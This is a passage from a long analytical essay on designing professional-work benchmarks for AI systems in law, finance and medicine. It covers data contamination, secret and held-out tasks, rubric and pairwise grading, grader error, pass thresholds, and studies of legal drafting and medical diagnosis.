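Both suites block internet access during the test, which stops a system from looking up the answers but not from reproducing answers it saw in training. DAYJOB therefore puts a marker string in every task, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when they filter their training data. Evaluators can also ask a finished model to continue the string, and if it does, it has probably trained on a document that contained it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a benchmark with a marker string, had accidentally got into the training data. Neither check catches copies from which somebody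 has removed the string, and a model that can't reproduce the string may still have learned the answers.

Held-out tasks are a stronger check. Surge AI has published 50 of DAYJOB's 80 finance tasks and releases the other 30 on request. A model that does much better on the public tasks may have seen them in training. But for a system that passes about 24% of tasks, a gap of up to 19 percentage points between groups of 50 and 30 could be due to chance. Some tasks are also harder than others, so a team should choose at random which ones to publish and compare each new model's gap with the gap for models released before the tasks were public.

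Secret tasks have the opposite weakness, because outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. Independent attempts at APEX-Agents tasks showed that even reviewed tasks can contain faults. Readers of a secret suite have to trust that somebody ran a similar check and that no developer got special access. In January 2025, the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the problems, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

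Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its provider, so they don't stay entirely secret. For its private tasks, METR requires the companies that host open models for it to support "zero data retention", which means they don't store what customers send. This rules out some hosts and can delay a measurement. Outsiders normally can't check that a provider keeps such a promise, though a written contract with penalties is better than a verbal assurance. Evaluators can avoid the problem with open models by running them on their own computers.

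A team building a professional suite could publish a random fifth of the tasks in full, so that readers can judge their quality, and let independent experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of each secret task, a short code computed from the files that would be different if anyone edited them. When the team retires a task, it would release the files, and anyone could check that they produce the same code. Replacing a published task means timing people on a new one, which costs most for the longest tasks, so those should stay secret the longest.

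## How can work be graded when there is no answer key?

To fit a success curve, every attempt has to be marked as a success or a failure, and for a legal memo or a sales proposal somebody has to make that judgment. Graders can check the work against a rubric, compare it with a professional's work, or decide whether a manager would accept it. Occasionally a team can wait for the real outcome. Each method sets a different threshold for success, and changing the threshold can change a horizon by as much as a year of AI progress.

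| Method | Example | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | DAYJOB | The work meets every criterion, or a set share of them |
| Pairwise comparison | GDPval | An expert finds the work at least as good as a professional's |
| Acceptance | MIT survey | A rater thinks a manager would use the work without edits |
| Real outcome | A court's ruling on a brief | The client wins |

### Building a rubric

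Experts should agree on general standards before they write criteria for individual tasks. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, legal experts first defined levels of performance for requirements that recur across tasks. They then wrote about 19 criteria per task and avoided testing the same legal point twice. Three experts worked on each task in separate rounds, and each earned \$44 to \$74 for writing criteria and a reference answer.

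*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a useful rule that makes a strict pass equivalent to a correct answer. The lawyers who wrote its 413 research questions included a criterion only if a correct answer had to meet it, and they judged that any answer meeting all the criteria would be correct. At least one other lawyer reviewed each question. The work took about four hours of lawyers' time per question, and each question had nine criteria on average.

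Most DAYJOB criteria check a fact, a figure or a recommendation. In the task with the mispriced South African share, a response meets one criterion if it puts the size of the error anywhere from \$25.5 million to \$25.9 million. To meet another, it must advise holding back the client's reports until somebody corrects the price, not just until somebody confirms the currency.

Rubrics also need criteria that forbid specific errors. If this rubric only rewarded finding problems, a system could score well by calling every price in the file suspicious. A memo therefore fails if it treats a correct share price as wrong because of a stock split. Other rubrics from Finley and colleagues forbid inventing test results, or recommending surgery on a wound that surgery could make worse. Such prohibitions make up 16% of the healthcare criteria and 8% of the finance criteria. Every task then goes through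 three layers of review to check that it is correct, complete and solvable from the files.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A grader can't apply a criterion that nobody wrote, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how much this matters in medicine. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model plant one error in each answer, such as a wrong dose, without changing the rest. They then scored both versions of each answer with the rubric from its benchmark.

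On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the damaged and undamaged answers. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no difference to the score. The best rubrics came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. Even with those rubrics, the undamaged answer scored higher only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 pairs of answers, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

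Rubrics were best at catching an error when a criterion named the fact that the error changed. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they missed most, because nobody can list in advance every number an answer might get wrong. HealthBench has only about 11 criteria per question, so DAYJOB's longer rubrics should cover more, but a report that takes a professional 20 hours can also contain many more errors.

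Farrow and colleagues tried two fixes, and both raised false alarms. Adding a criterion for each known type of error caught 91% of the fabricated evidence but also flagged real studies as fabricated. Checking every claim against search results caught about 78% of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified those answers. A professional suite could instead let an expert grader fail work for any serious error the rubric doesn't cover, as long as the grader describes the error and a second expert confirms it.

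### Comparing two pieces of work

Experts find it easier to say which of two memos is better than to score one memo on its own. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers graded the same work both ways. For each of 30 legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions from prompts designed to produce different levels of quality. The rankings from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended quality order, compared with 0.15 for the rankings from rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

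Comparison has a smaller advantage over rubric scoring for a time horizon, which depends on individual verdicts. A single comparison favoured the intended version 67% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54% of the time. The 0.91 comes from combining dozens of comparisons per task. The prompts may also have changed depth and presentation more than legal correctness, which would favour comparison over a checklist of legal points.

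Comparisons still take time. In GDPval, experts spent an average of 109 minutes on their first review of a task, or 27% of the time the task's writers said the work takes. The budget for a 100-task suite allowed only 10% for grading. Grading one AI system at GDPval's rate would take experts nearly 2,000 hours instead of 735, and would cost about \$290,000 in law.

The bigger obstacle is that work can lose a comparison and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts called it bad or catastrophic in 29% of the ratings, acceptable but weaker in about half, and preferred it after all in 23%. Adding the usable losses to GPT-5's win rate of about 39% means that roughly 82% of its work was fit to use.

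To set a pass line using comparisons, a team could first have experts choose, for each task, a piece of human work that they consider barely acceptable. The AI system would pass if graders found its work at least as good as that piece.

### Would a manager accept it?

Asking whether a manager would accept the work gives a direct yes or no, but the answer depends heavily on how demanding the imagined manager is. Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each passing score in the MIT survey. When work passes with a score of 7 or higher, meaning a manager could use it at all, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours. The horizon falls to 2.6 hours when work must score at least 8, the quality of an average worker, and to 0.2 seconds when it must be better than average. The survey's nearly flat curves exaggerate these differences.

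Software can be graded both by automatic tests and by people, so METR could compare the two. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the automatic tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its solutions in full and found none that the project could have used without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would take 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original maintainers took on the average task.

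That sample was tiny, the reviewers knew that AI had written the code, and both projects have very high standards. METR (2026) ran a better study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and some human ones, without being told which were which. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old. METR also notes that the models got only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

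A drop of that size can shorten a horizon considerably. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon becomes about four times shorter if success at some task length falls from 60% to 30%. Rubric grading could miss a similar gap in legal and financial work, because a memo can contain every required point and still need an hour of rewriting before it can go to a client.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Grading by real outcomes avoids arguments about criteria, but outcomes depend on much besides the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues explain that a court's decision is a poor measure of a legal brief, since a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours its side. Patients can likewise recover after poor advice or get worse after good advice. In sales, whether a customer signs is a clear outcome, but it also depends on price and luck.

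Researchers need many cases to average out this noise. If good briefs win 55% of the time and mediocre ones 45%, researchers would need about 390 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the rulings might take years. They would then know which group of briefs was better on average, but still not whether any particular brief was a success. Outcomes are more useful for writing rubrics. If a later biopsy established a patient's diagnosis, the experts can base their criteria on it.

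### How the pass line moves the horizon

This table shows how quickly strict pass rates fall as rubrics get longer, if a system has the same independent chance of meeting each criterion:

| Criteria | 98% chance for each | 99% chance for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% |

Longer tasks usually have longer rubrics, so this effect alone can produce a success curve. Suppose experts write ten criteria for each hour of human time. A system that meets 98% of criteria then has a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours. Between one and eight hours, the curve's slope is 0.8 to 1.2 per doubling of task length, steeper than METR's average for software. If the experts wrote 20 criteria per hour and the system met each just as reliably, its horizon would fall to 1.7 hours.

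Some of this fall is real, because a long contract has more clauses to get right and one bad clause can ruin it. The rest depends on how finely the experts happen to divide the work, so it is valuable to require that every criterion be necessary.

Errors also cluster, so strict pass rates are higher than the simple calculation predicts. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested systems on the company Harvey's legal benchmark, which has 1,251 tasks and a median of 57 criteria per task. The best systems met about 90% of the criteria. If their errors had been independent, they would have passed about 0.25% of tasks with 57 criteria, but they passed about 12% of the whole set. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that by October 2026 the leading model fully passed about a quarter of Harvey's tasks.

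Relaxing the pass line raises scores sharply. The last column of this table gives a rough horizon for Claude Opus 5.5 in healthcare, assuming that every DAYJOB task takes 7.5 hours and that the slope is 0.6:

| Pass line | Healthcare | Finance | Rough horizon in healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% | 2 hours |
| All but one | 37.8% | 32.9% | 4 hours |
| 90% of criteria | 62.4% | 58.3% | 13.5 hours |

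The longest of these horizons is more than six times the shortest, although the system did the same work. At METR's recent pace for software, horizons take nearly a year to grow sixfold.

A pass mark below 100% can let through work that contains the one error that matters, because DAYJOB counts all criteria equally. In the task with the mispriced share, a memo could identify the \$25.7 million error but still approve sending the reports once somebody confirms the currency. It might miss only one of the 20 criteria and pass at 95%, but the client would get wrong reports.

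Weighting the criteria helps only partly. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for forbidden behaviour. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the formula, where $w_j$ is the points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if not:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}$$

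If an otherwise perfect answer contains a dangerous error worth −8 points, it scores 73% when the positive criteria add up to 30 points and 87% when they add up to 60. *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark with its own weighted rubric, counts an answer as correct at 80% or more. At that threshold, the same error would fail the answer on the short rubric but not on the long one. As rubrics grow, a strict pass makes the success curve steeper, whereas a weighted score can make it flatter.

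A better rule is to have experts mark the decisive criteria in advance, then pass work that meets all of them and, say, 90% of the rest. In *Legal Research Bench*, 13 models passed 27% of questions on average when they had to meet every criterion and cite valid sources. They missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria on only 29.5% of questions, so up to 70% would have passed if only those criteria counted. Many of the other failures were substantive, such as a missing statute, so the lighter criteria should still count. Reasonable experts will disagree about where to set the pass mark, so a suite's designers should choose one before testing any model and also publish the horizon at two or three others.

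### How far do graders agree?

In GDPval, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time about which of two pieces of work was better, and the model judge agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Graders who chose at random would already reach 50 to 56%, because the formula counts half an agreement when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. If every comparison had a right answer and experts erred independently, 70.8% agreement would mean that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time.

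Physicians have similar trouble agreeing when they grade with rubrics. HealthBench reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and its model judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two physicians passing answers at random, each at the overall rate of 77%, would disagree on 35%.

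Replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed mostly on borderline answers. Missing context or ambiguity in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Suite builders can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by completing their case files, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

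Model judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, at least on single criteria. Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers and three models grade 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the lawyers on 87.4%, while pairs of lawyers agreed on 83.4%. The comparison slightly favors the model, because a majority of three is less erratic than any one lawyer. In medicine, *ClinConsensus* (2026) checked a model judge on 82,500 decisions. The judge's average score against two groups of physicians was 0.826, on a measure that gives equal weight to criteria met and unmet. There is less evidence for finance. DAYJOB's judge can open files and recalculate figures, but Finley and colleagues report no check of its verdicts against experts.

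When work must meet every criterion to pass, a judge's small errors in one direction add up. A judge that wrongly fails 1% of the criteria a system has met, independently each time, would pass perfect work only 61% of the time on a 50-criterion rubric. This is one reason Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge, which wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the lawyers equally often, but it wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%, so it would have been too harsh.

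Model judges also have known biases. They can favour longer answers, or favour one of two answers because of the order in which they are presented. HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians, adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). GDPval's judge, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts when grading work by capable OpenAI models. DAYJOB's judge is Claude Opus 4.8, and another Claude model leads both of its rankings. There is no evidence that the judge favoured that model, but regrading a sample with another company's model would be an inexpensive way to check.

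*RubricEval* (2026) tested how well judges can tell whether an answer follows instructions. Judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, but even widely used judges struggled with the hard cases.

### What grading errors do to a horizon

Suppose graders get 15% of verdicts wrong in each direction, at random. Two such graders would agree 74.5% of the time, which is better than GDPval's experts. If the true success rate is $p$ and the error rate is $e$, the measured rate is

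$$p_{\text{measured}} = e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

A true success rate of 95% is then measured as 81.5%. Scores range from 15% for a system that always fails to 85% for one that always succeeds. A true rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, so the 50% horizon does not move, but the curve around it is about 30% flatter. Fitting an ordinary logistic curve to these results can still move the horizon if most of the tasks lie on one side of it.

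The 80% horizon suffers much more. For the imaginary system with a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6, reading the horizons off the measured success rates gives:

| Grading errors | A true 95% reads as | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% in both directions | 81.5% | 5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 15% of failures pass | 96% | 7.5 hours | 77 minutes |
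| 15% of successes fail | 81% | 3.3 hours | 12 minutes |

One-sided errors also shift the 50% horizon, by a factor of 1.5 in this example and 2.7 if the slope is 0.25. The planted medical errors suggest that rubrics let too much bad work pass, while strict pass rules with dozens of criteria reject some good work. A suite could easily have both problems, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

Taking the majority verdict of three graders would cut a 15% error rate to 6% if their errors were independent. The gain will be smaller in practice, because graders tend to make mistakes on the same borderline work. A team can also estimate the graders' error rates by having a panel of senior experts regrade a sample, then account for them by fitting a success curve with a ceiling below 100% and a floor above zero, a correction that matters most for 80% horizons.

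### Grading human work by the same rule

DAYJOB gives no pass rate for professionals. If they met every criterion only 30% of the time, the benchmark's top-scoring model would nearly match them. No professional task suite outside software appears to have published a pass rate for professionals based on blind grading.

In METR's study of code changes, maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, mixed in with AI-written ones, and accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divides each AI system's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a system at 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. This assumes that all the human changes were good and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad changes, the adjusted score is too high. The 68% also isn't a fair estimate of how often a person succeeds at the first attempt, because the human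 changes had already been through review.

The comparison also made METR's result less dependent on where the pass line was set. When METR passed any change the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, about 85% of the human changes passed. The AI systems' adjusted scores were still only about half their automatic test scores.

A professional suite can get its human pass rate from the baseliners' timed attempts, which graders have to assess anyway. Human and AI attempts must meet the same passing standard because it determines the human times as well as the AI scores. A lawyer might write an acceptable contract review in three hours but need five to meet every criterion. If the suite used the three-hour time but required the AI system to meet every criterion, the system's measured horizon would be too short.

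Graders shouldn't know whose work they are reading, though removing names may not be enough. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A team can put all the work into one template, delete references that identify the model, and ask graders afterwards to guess which pieces came from AI. If they guess well, the team can compare how they graded human and AI work of similar quality.

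## What would a suite measure in law and medicine?

In law, a suite would mostly measure how well AI systems read, check and write documents. Longer documents give a system more chances to make mistakes, so a time horizon could plausibly work. Time horizons suit medicine less well, because a diagnosis that four in five doctors miss may take each of them 12 minutes, while a routine appeal to an insurer takes a morning. In the MIT survey, task length had no detectable effect on AI success in legal or healthcare jobs, but the survey used short prompts, so it didn't test work on whole case files.

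### Legal tasks from minutes to weeks

| Task | Rough human time | Finished work | Main difficulty for a suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause lookup | 5 to 15 minutes | The clause and what it means | A later amendment may have changed it |
| Contract review | 2 to 6 hours | Marked-up contract, list of risks | Lawyers differ on which risks matter |
| Research memo | 1 to 2 days | An answer with its legal authorities | Somebody has to check every authority |
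| Brief | 1 to 3 weeks | An argument ready to file | Very different briefs can be equally good |
| Due diligence on a company | 3 to 8 weeks | Report on hundreds of contracts | Most of the work divides into short tasks |

These times are planning guesses for a lawyer who is new to the client. APEX-Agents reports that its experts estimated its law tasks at 2.4 hours on average, so the suite probably has few tasks that take as long as writing a brief.

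Much of due diligence, which looks like the longest task, consists of short tasks, such as checking each contract for a clause that lets the customer leave if the company is sold. One person then has to consider the findings together and work out what they mean for the deal, for instance by noticing that the three customers with such a clause bring in 70% of the revenue. A suite should supply the findings and time this analysis separately.

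### What the legal benchmarks show

Zhang and colleagues gathered the best published scores on six legal benchmarks up to October 2026:

| Benchmark | Content | Best score with partial credit | Best share with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Legal reasoning questions | 89% | Not applicable |
| Legal Research Bench | Research questions | Not given | 55% |
| Harvey's benchmark | 1,251 tasks in 24 practice areas | 83% | 25% |
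| LegalReasonBench | 50 long matters in 122 assignments | 51% | No matter completed |
| ContractBench | 350 contract reviews | 58% | Not given |
| RedlineBench | Negotiations over software contracts | 50% | Not given |

The authors work for micro1, which publishes the last three. Harvey's two figures also come from different models. The 83% is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was a generation behind by October.

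Even so, the two scoring rules give very different results. On LegalReasonBench, the best model earns about half of the weighted points, but no model has finished a single matter. A half-correct matter is of little use to a supervising lawyer who doesn't know which parts are correct.

Rubric length alone could explain the gap between 55% on the research questions and 25% on the longer tasks in Harvey's benchmark, so the gap doesn't show that AI handles research questions much better. The research questions have about nine criteria each, and Harvey's tasks have a median of 57. A system with an independent 94% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 57% of nine-criterion questions and only 3% of 57-criterion tasks. The leading system's 25% is well above that 3%.

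Scores are also rising at different speeds on the two benchmarks. The top score on Harvey's benchmark rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October, while the top score on Legal Research Bench rose from 48% in July to 55% in October. Nobody has measured how steeply success falls with task length on either benchmark, but if it fell at METR's average slope for software, 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, the time horizon would be doubling every two months on Harvey's benchmark and every six months on Legal Research Bench.

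The relative difficulty of practice areas varies between benchmarks. On Harvey's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 86% of criteria in intellectual property and 80% in real estate. On ContractBench the order was reversed, with seven models averaging 52% on intellectual property licences and 64% on commercial leases. The type of task evidently matters more than the practice area, so a suite should group its results by task type.

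A single score also seems unlikely to capture a model's ability across professional work. GPT-6 Astra came second in both halves of DAYJOB but had the lowest average of the seven models on ContractBench. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 1% or less of DAYJOB's tasks, had a higher average on ContractBench.

None of these scores comes with times for human lawyers. The closest data are in two 2025 reports by the testing company Vals AI. The February report compared legal AI tools with lawyers on seven kinds of task. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts and researching company filings, but the tools were six to 80 times faster. In the October report, on legal research, lawyers scored 69% and four AI products scored 74% to 78%. However, average speeds for a kind of work aren't enough to calculate a time horizon, and the products tested are more than a year old.

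### Legal AI outside the benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also looked for effects on the legal market. Excluding prisoners' petitions, the share of federal civil cases in which a party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, then reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Compared with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The increase was concentrated in suits where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%. Small claims in California, which need only a one-page form, didn't increase.

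Companies, by contrast, have not visibly moved legal work in-house. The share of lawyers employed in the private sector who worked outside law firms was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI is not yet reliable enough on complex work to replace outside counsel. That may be right, but the employment data stop in 2024, so they can't show what companies did with the much stronger systems of 2026.

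The court figures are a reason to include complaints among a suite's drafting tasks, since members of the public apparently now write them with AI and file them without a lawyer reading them first. Acceptance by the court would be far too low a pass mark. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often than others, although that may be because people with weak cases are more likely to go without a lawyer.

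### Jurisdiction, citations and late failures

The right answer to a legal question depends on the place and the date, so every task needs a stated jurisdiction and an "as of" date, and the professionals the team times need to practise in that jurisdiction. A suite can't cover all 50 US states at every task length. It's more realistic to choose two or three states plus federal law and say that the horizon applies only to those. Somebody also has to review the tasks every year, because if a legislature changes a rule, a system that gives the new answer would fail under the old rubric.

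Invented citations are the best-known failure of legal AI. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm \$5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Today's models are much better, but checking citations is still laborious because a citation can be wrong in four ways. The case may not exist, may not support the point, may no longer be good law, or may not bind the court in question. A program can test whether the case exists, and a commercial citation service helps check whether it is still good law. A lawyer usually has to read the case to tell whether it supports the point.

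Longer legal documents should fail much more often, partly because they contain more citations. Suppose a system gets 1% of its citations badly wrong, independently each time, and one such error fails the work. A memo with five citations then fails 5% of the time for this reason alone, and a brief with 40 fails 33% of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the brief fails only 4% of the time.

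Some flaws in legal work stay hidden for years. A vague clause on price increases does no harm until the parties disagree, and most contracts never reach a court. To build a task from one that did, a team can take a clause the court found ambiguous, rebuild the file as it stood on the day of signing, change the names and facts, and ask for a review of the contract. Because a ruling makes a flaw look obvious, the team should first show the clause to several lawyers who don't know the case, and make spotting the flaw a grading criterion only if most of them see it.

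### One legal task, from request to grade

The following task is invented but uses real law. A company in Texas tells its lawyer that Dana left for a competitor on Friday, and asks for a letter enforcing her non-compete to go out that day.

The folder holds 16 documents. They include Dana's employment agreement, which has a one-year ban on working for competitors and a clause choosing Texas law, and a log showing that she downloaded the customer list in her last week. Most of the rest are benefits forms. One personnel form records that Dana moved to San Diego two years ago and has worked there since. California law voids nearly all such bans on employees, wherever they signed them, and bars employers from trying to enforce them. The folder comes with a fixed collection of Texas, California and federal law.

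The rubric might include these criteria:

- The response points out that Dana works in California and that its courts are very unlikely to enforce the ban, despite the Texas clause.
- It advises against any letter that threatens to enforce the ban.
- It drafts a narrower letter about the customer list, relying on the confidentiality clause and trade-secret law.

Writing the letter that the client asked for is the fatal error. Good lawyers disagree about whether the company should quickly sue in Texas, so the rubric doesn't require either answer.

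Suppose three employment lawyers attempt the task. Two succeed, in three and five hours, which gives a geometric mean of 3.9 hours. The third misses the personnel form and sends the forbidden letter after 70 minutes. This failure is faster than the successes because the lawyer who overlooks the problem spends no time dealing with it. As with other failures that a professional doesn't notice, the suite's builders should publish the failure but leave its time out of the human time.

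A second version of the file tests whether a system understands the point or objects to everything. In this version, the personnel form lists Dana as still working in Dallas, so a letter enforcing the ban becomes reasonable, because Texas allows such bans within limits. The two versions should go to different lawyers and together count as little more than one task.

### Which legal work a suite can handle now

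Researchers can already time lawyers on clause lookups, contract reviews, research memos and letters, and have other lawyers grade the results. The obstacles are money and confidentiality. Briefs are harder, mainly because two good briefs may share almost no arguments. Graders could compare each brief with one that a panel considers barely acceptable, but timing each attempt would take weeks.

A suite could measure some negotiation. RedlineBench runs software-contract negotiations over several turns and grades them with lawyers' rubrics, but a simulated opponent has no budget or boss and doesn't lose its temper. Preparing a nervous witness or persuading a client to settle leaves no document to grade, so the suite's results would have to list such work as not covered.

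### The medical encounter

Medical work involves seeing patients, diagnosing them and doing a lot of paperwork, and AI systems can be much better at some of these tasks than at others.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model matched or beat doctors on real emergency cases. The model worked from the text of the record, which contained what somebody else had already noticed and written down. Doctors also use images, sounds and the patient's manner. When they see a patient, they can press on the abdomen or notice that the patient's husband answers every question.

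Medical schools test students' clinical skills using actors who play patients and examiners who fill in a checklist. A suite could test history-taking the same way, by voice or text. The length of the conversation would be a poor measure of difficulty, however, because a talkative patient with a cold can take longer than a terse one with a heart attack. A language model can't physically examine a patient, so the suite has to supply the findings on request, which means it tests diagnosis rather than examination.

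### Microsoft's study of diagnosis

The most elaborate test of diagnosis so far appeared in *Science* in October 2026. It evaluated Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which receives each case in stages. The system decides what to ask, which tests to order and what to do next as the results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

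Nori, Daswani and colleagues set out the design in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and releases only what was asked for. If the original case lacks a test result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because early trials showed that the reply "not available" revealed which tests were irrelevant. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that leaked the diagnosis.

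MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used on its own, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of \$3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for \$795.

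Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the newer results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the doctors scored only 22% on the journal cases without textbooks or internet searches. Reference materials thus doubled their odds of a correct diagnosis, which shows how much a human baseline depends on the tools permitted.

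The doctors were generalists, and in a hospital such cases would go to specialists or a team. The journal cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't be used to measure how often a system finds a disease that isn't there. These problems limit the comparison, but they alone are unlikely to explain a lead of 33 points on the more typical cases. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

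In the table, the doctors did better on the emergency cases than on the journal cases, while MAI-DxO did slightly better on the journal cases. This is weak evidence that tasks that are hard for doctors may not be hard for AI, because the case files differ in style as well as difficulty.

### A hard diagnosis in 12 minutes

In the preprint, Nori and colleagues did record how long the doctors took. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on each journal case, asked 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests and were right 19.9% of the time. The best doctor was right 41% of the time. They had no time limit, but they were asked to complete as many cases as they could, which may have hurried them.

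A time horizon calculated from these minutes is meaningless. If every case is treated as a 12-minute task and the slope is 0.6, a system that gets 83% right has a 50% horizon of about an hour and a quarter, which sounds modest for a system that far outperformed the doctors. With METR's minimum slope of 0.25, the system's horizon would be 16 hours. The doctors' horizon, at a slope of 0.6, would be about two and a half minutes.

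Dividing the doctors' total time by their correct diagnoses gives 59 minutes per success, but that figure is no better. It wrongly implies that a doctor who worked for an hour would probably reach the right diagnosis. The doctors stopped because they had reached an answer, and most of their answers were wrong. The hard part is recognising the disease, which doctors do quickly if they do it at all. A doctor who has never heard of a rare tumour won't think of it in the second hour either, at least without books or colleagues.

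The simulation also removes the wait for test results, but waiting wouldn't count as human time anyway. A better measure of human time might be the combined hours of the specialists who eventually solved the case. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison for such a system is one physician or a hospital team, and that choice could change the human time from minutes to days.

A medical suite should therefore keep diagnosis out of its success curve. It can instead report the AI's diagnostic accuracy beside that of doctors working under the same conditions, with the number and cost of the tests each ordered. Diagnoses are unusually easy to grade because the cases have an established answer. Nori and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the established one. Their model judge and in-house doctors disagreed on five of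 112 diagnoses. Physicians disagree far more often when they grade open-ended health advice.

The suite should grade more than the final answer. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were good at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms. That list matters most early on, when a doctor has to decide what to rule out before sending a patient home.

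### Medical paperwork

A time horizon works much better for paperwork. A discharge summary takes longer to write when the patient stayed longer and the chart is messier, and the same is probably true for AI. Hospital activity logs can supply some of the human times.

Short tasks of this kind already exist. MedAgentBench, which Finley and colleagues cite, has 300 tasks in a simulated health-record system. A typical task is to look up a patient's latest magnesium level and order a replacement dose if the level is low. A program can check the order, much as it can check code. The best model in early 2025 passed about 70% of the tasks, but that score is now largely out of date.

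DAYJOB's healthcare tasks are newer and far longer. One is to find out why an insurer refused a treatment and draft the appeal. Another is to write a summary of a child's chart for doctors, a version for the family, and letters to the paediatrician and each subspecialist. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's rubric-based test for clinicians, is useful for checking medical advice, but it isn't obvious how long a human would take to produce a chat answer.

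### "Textbook Bell's Palsy"

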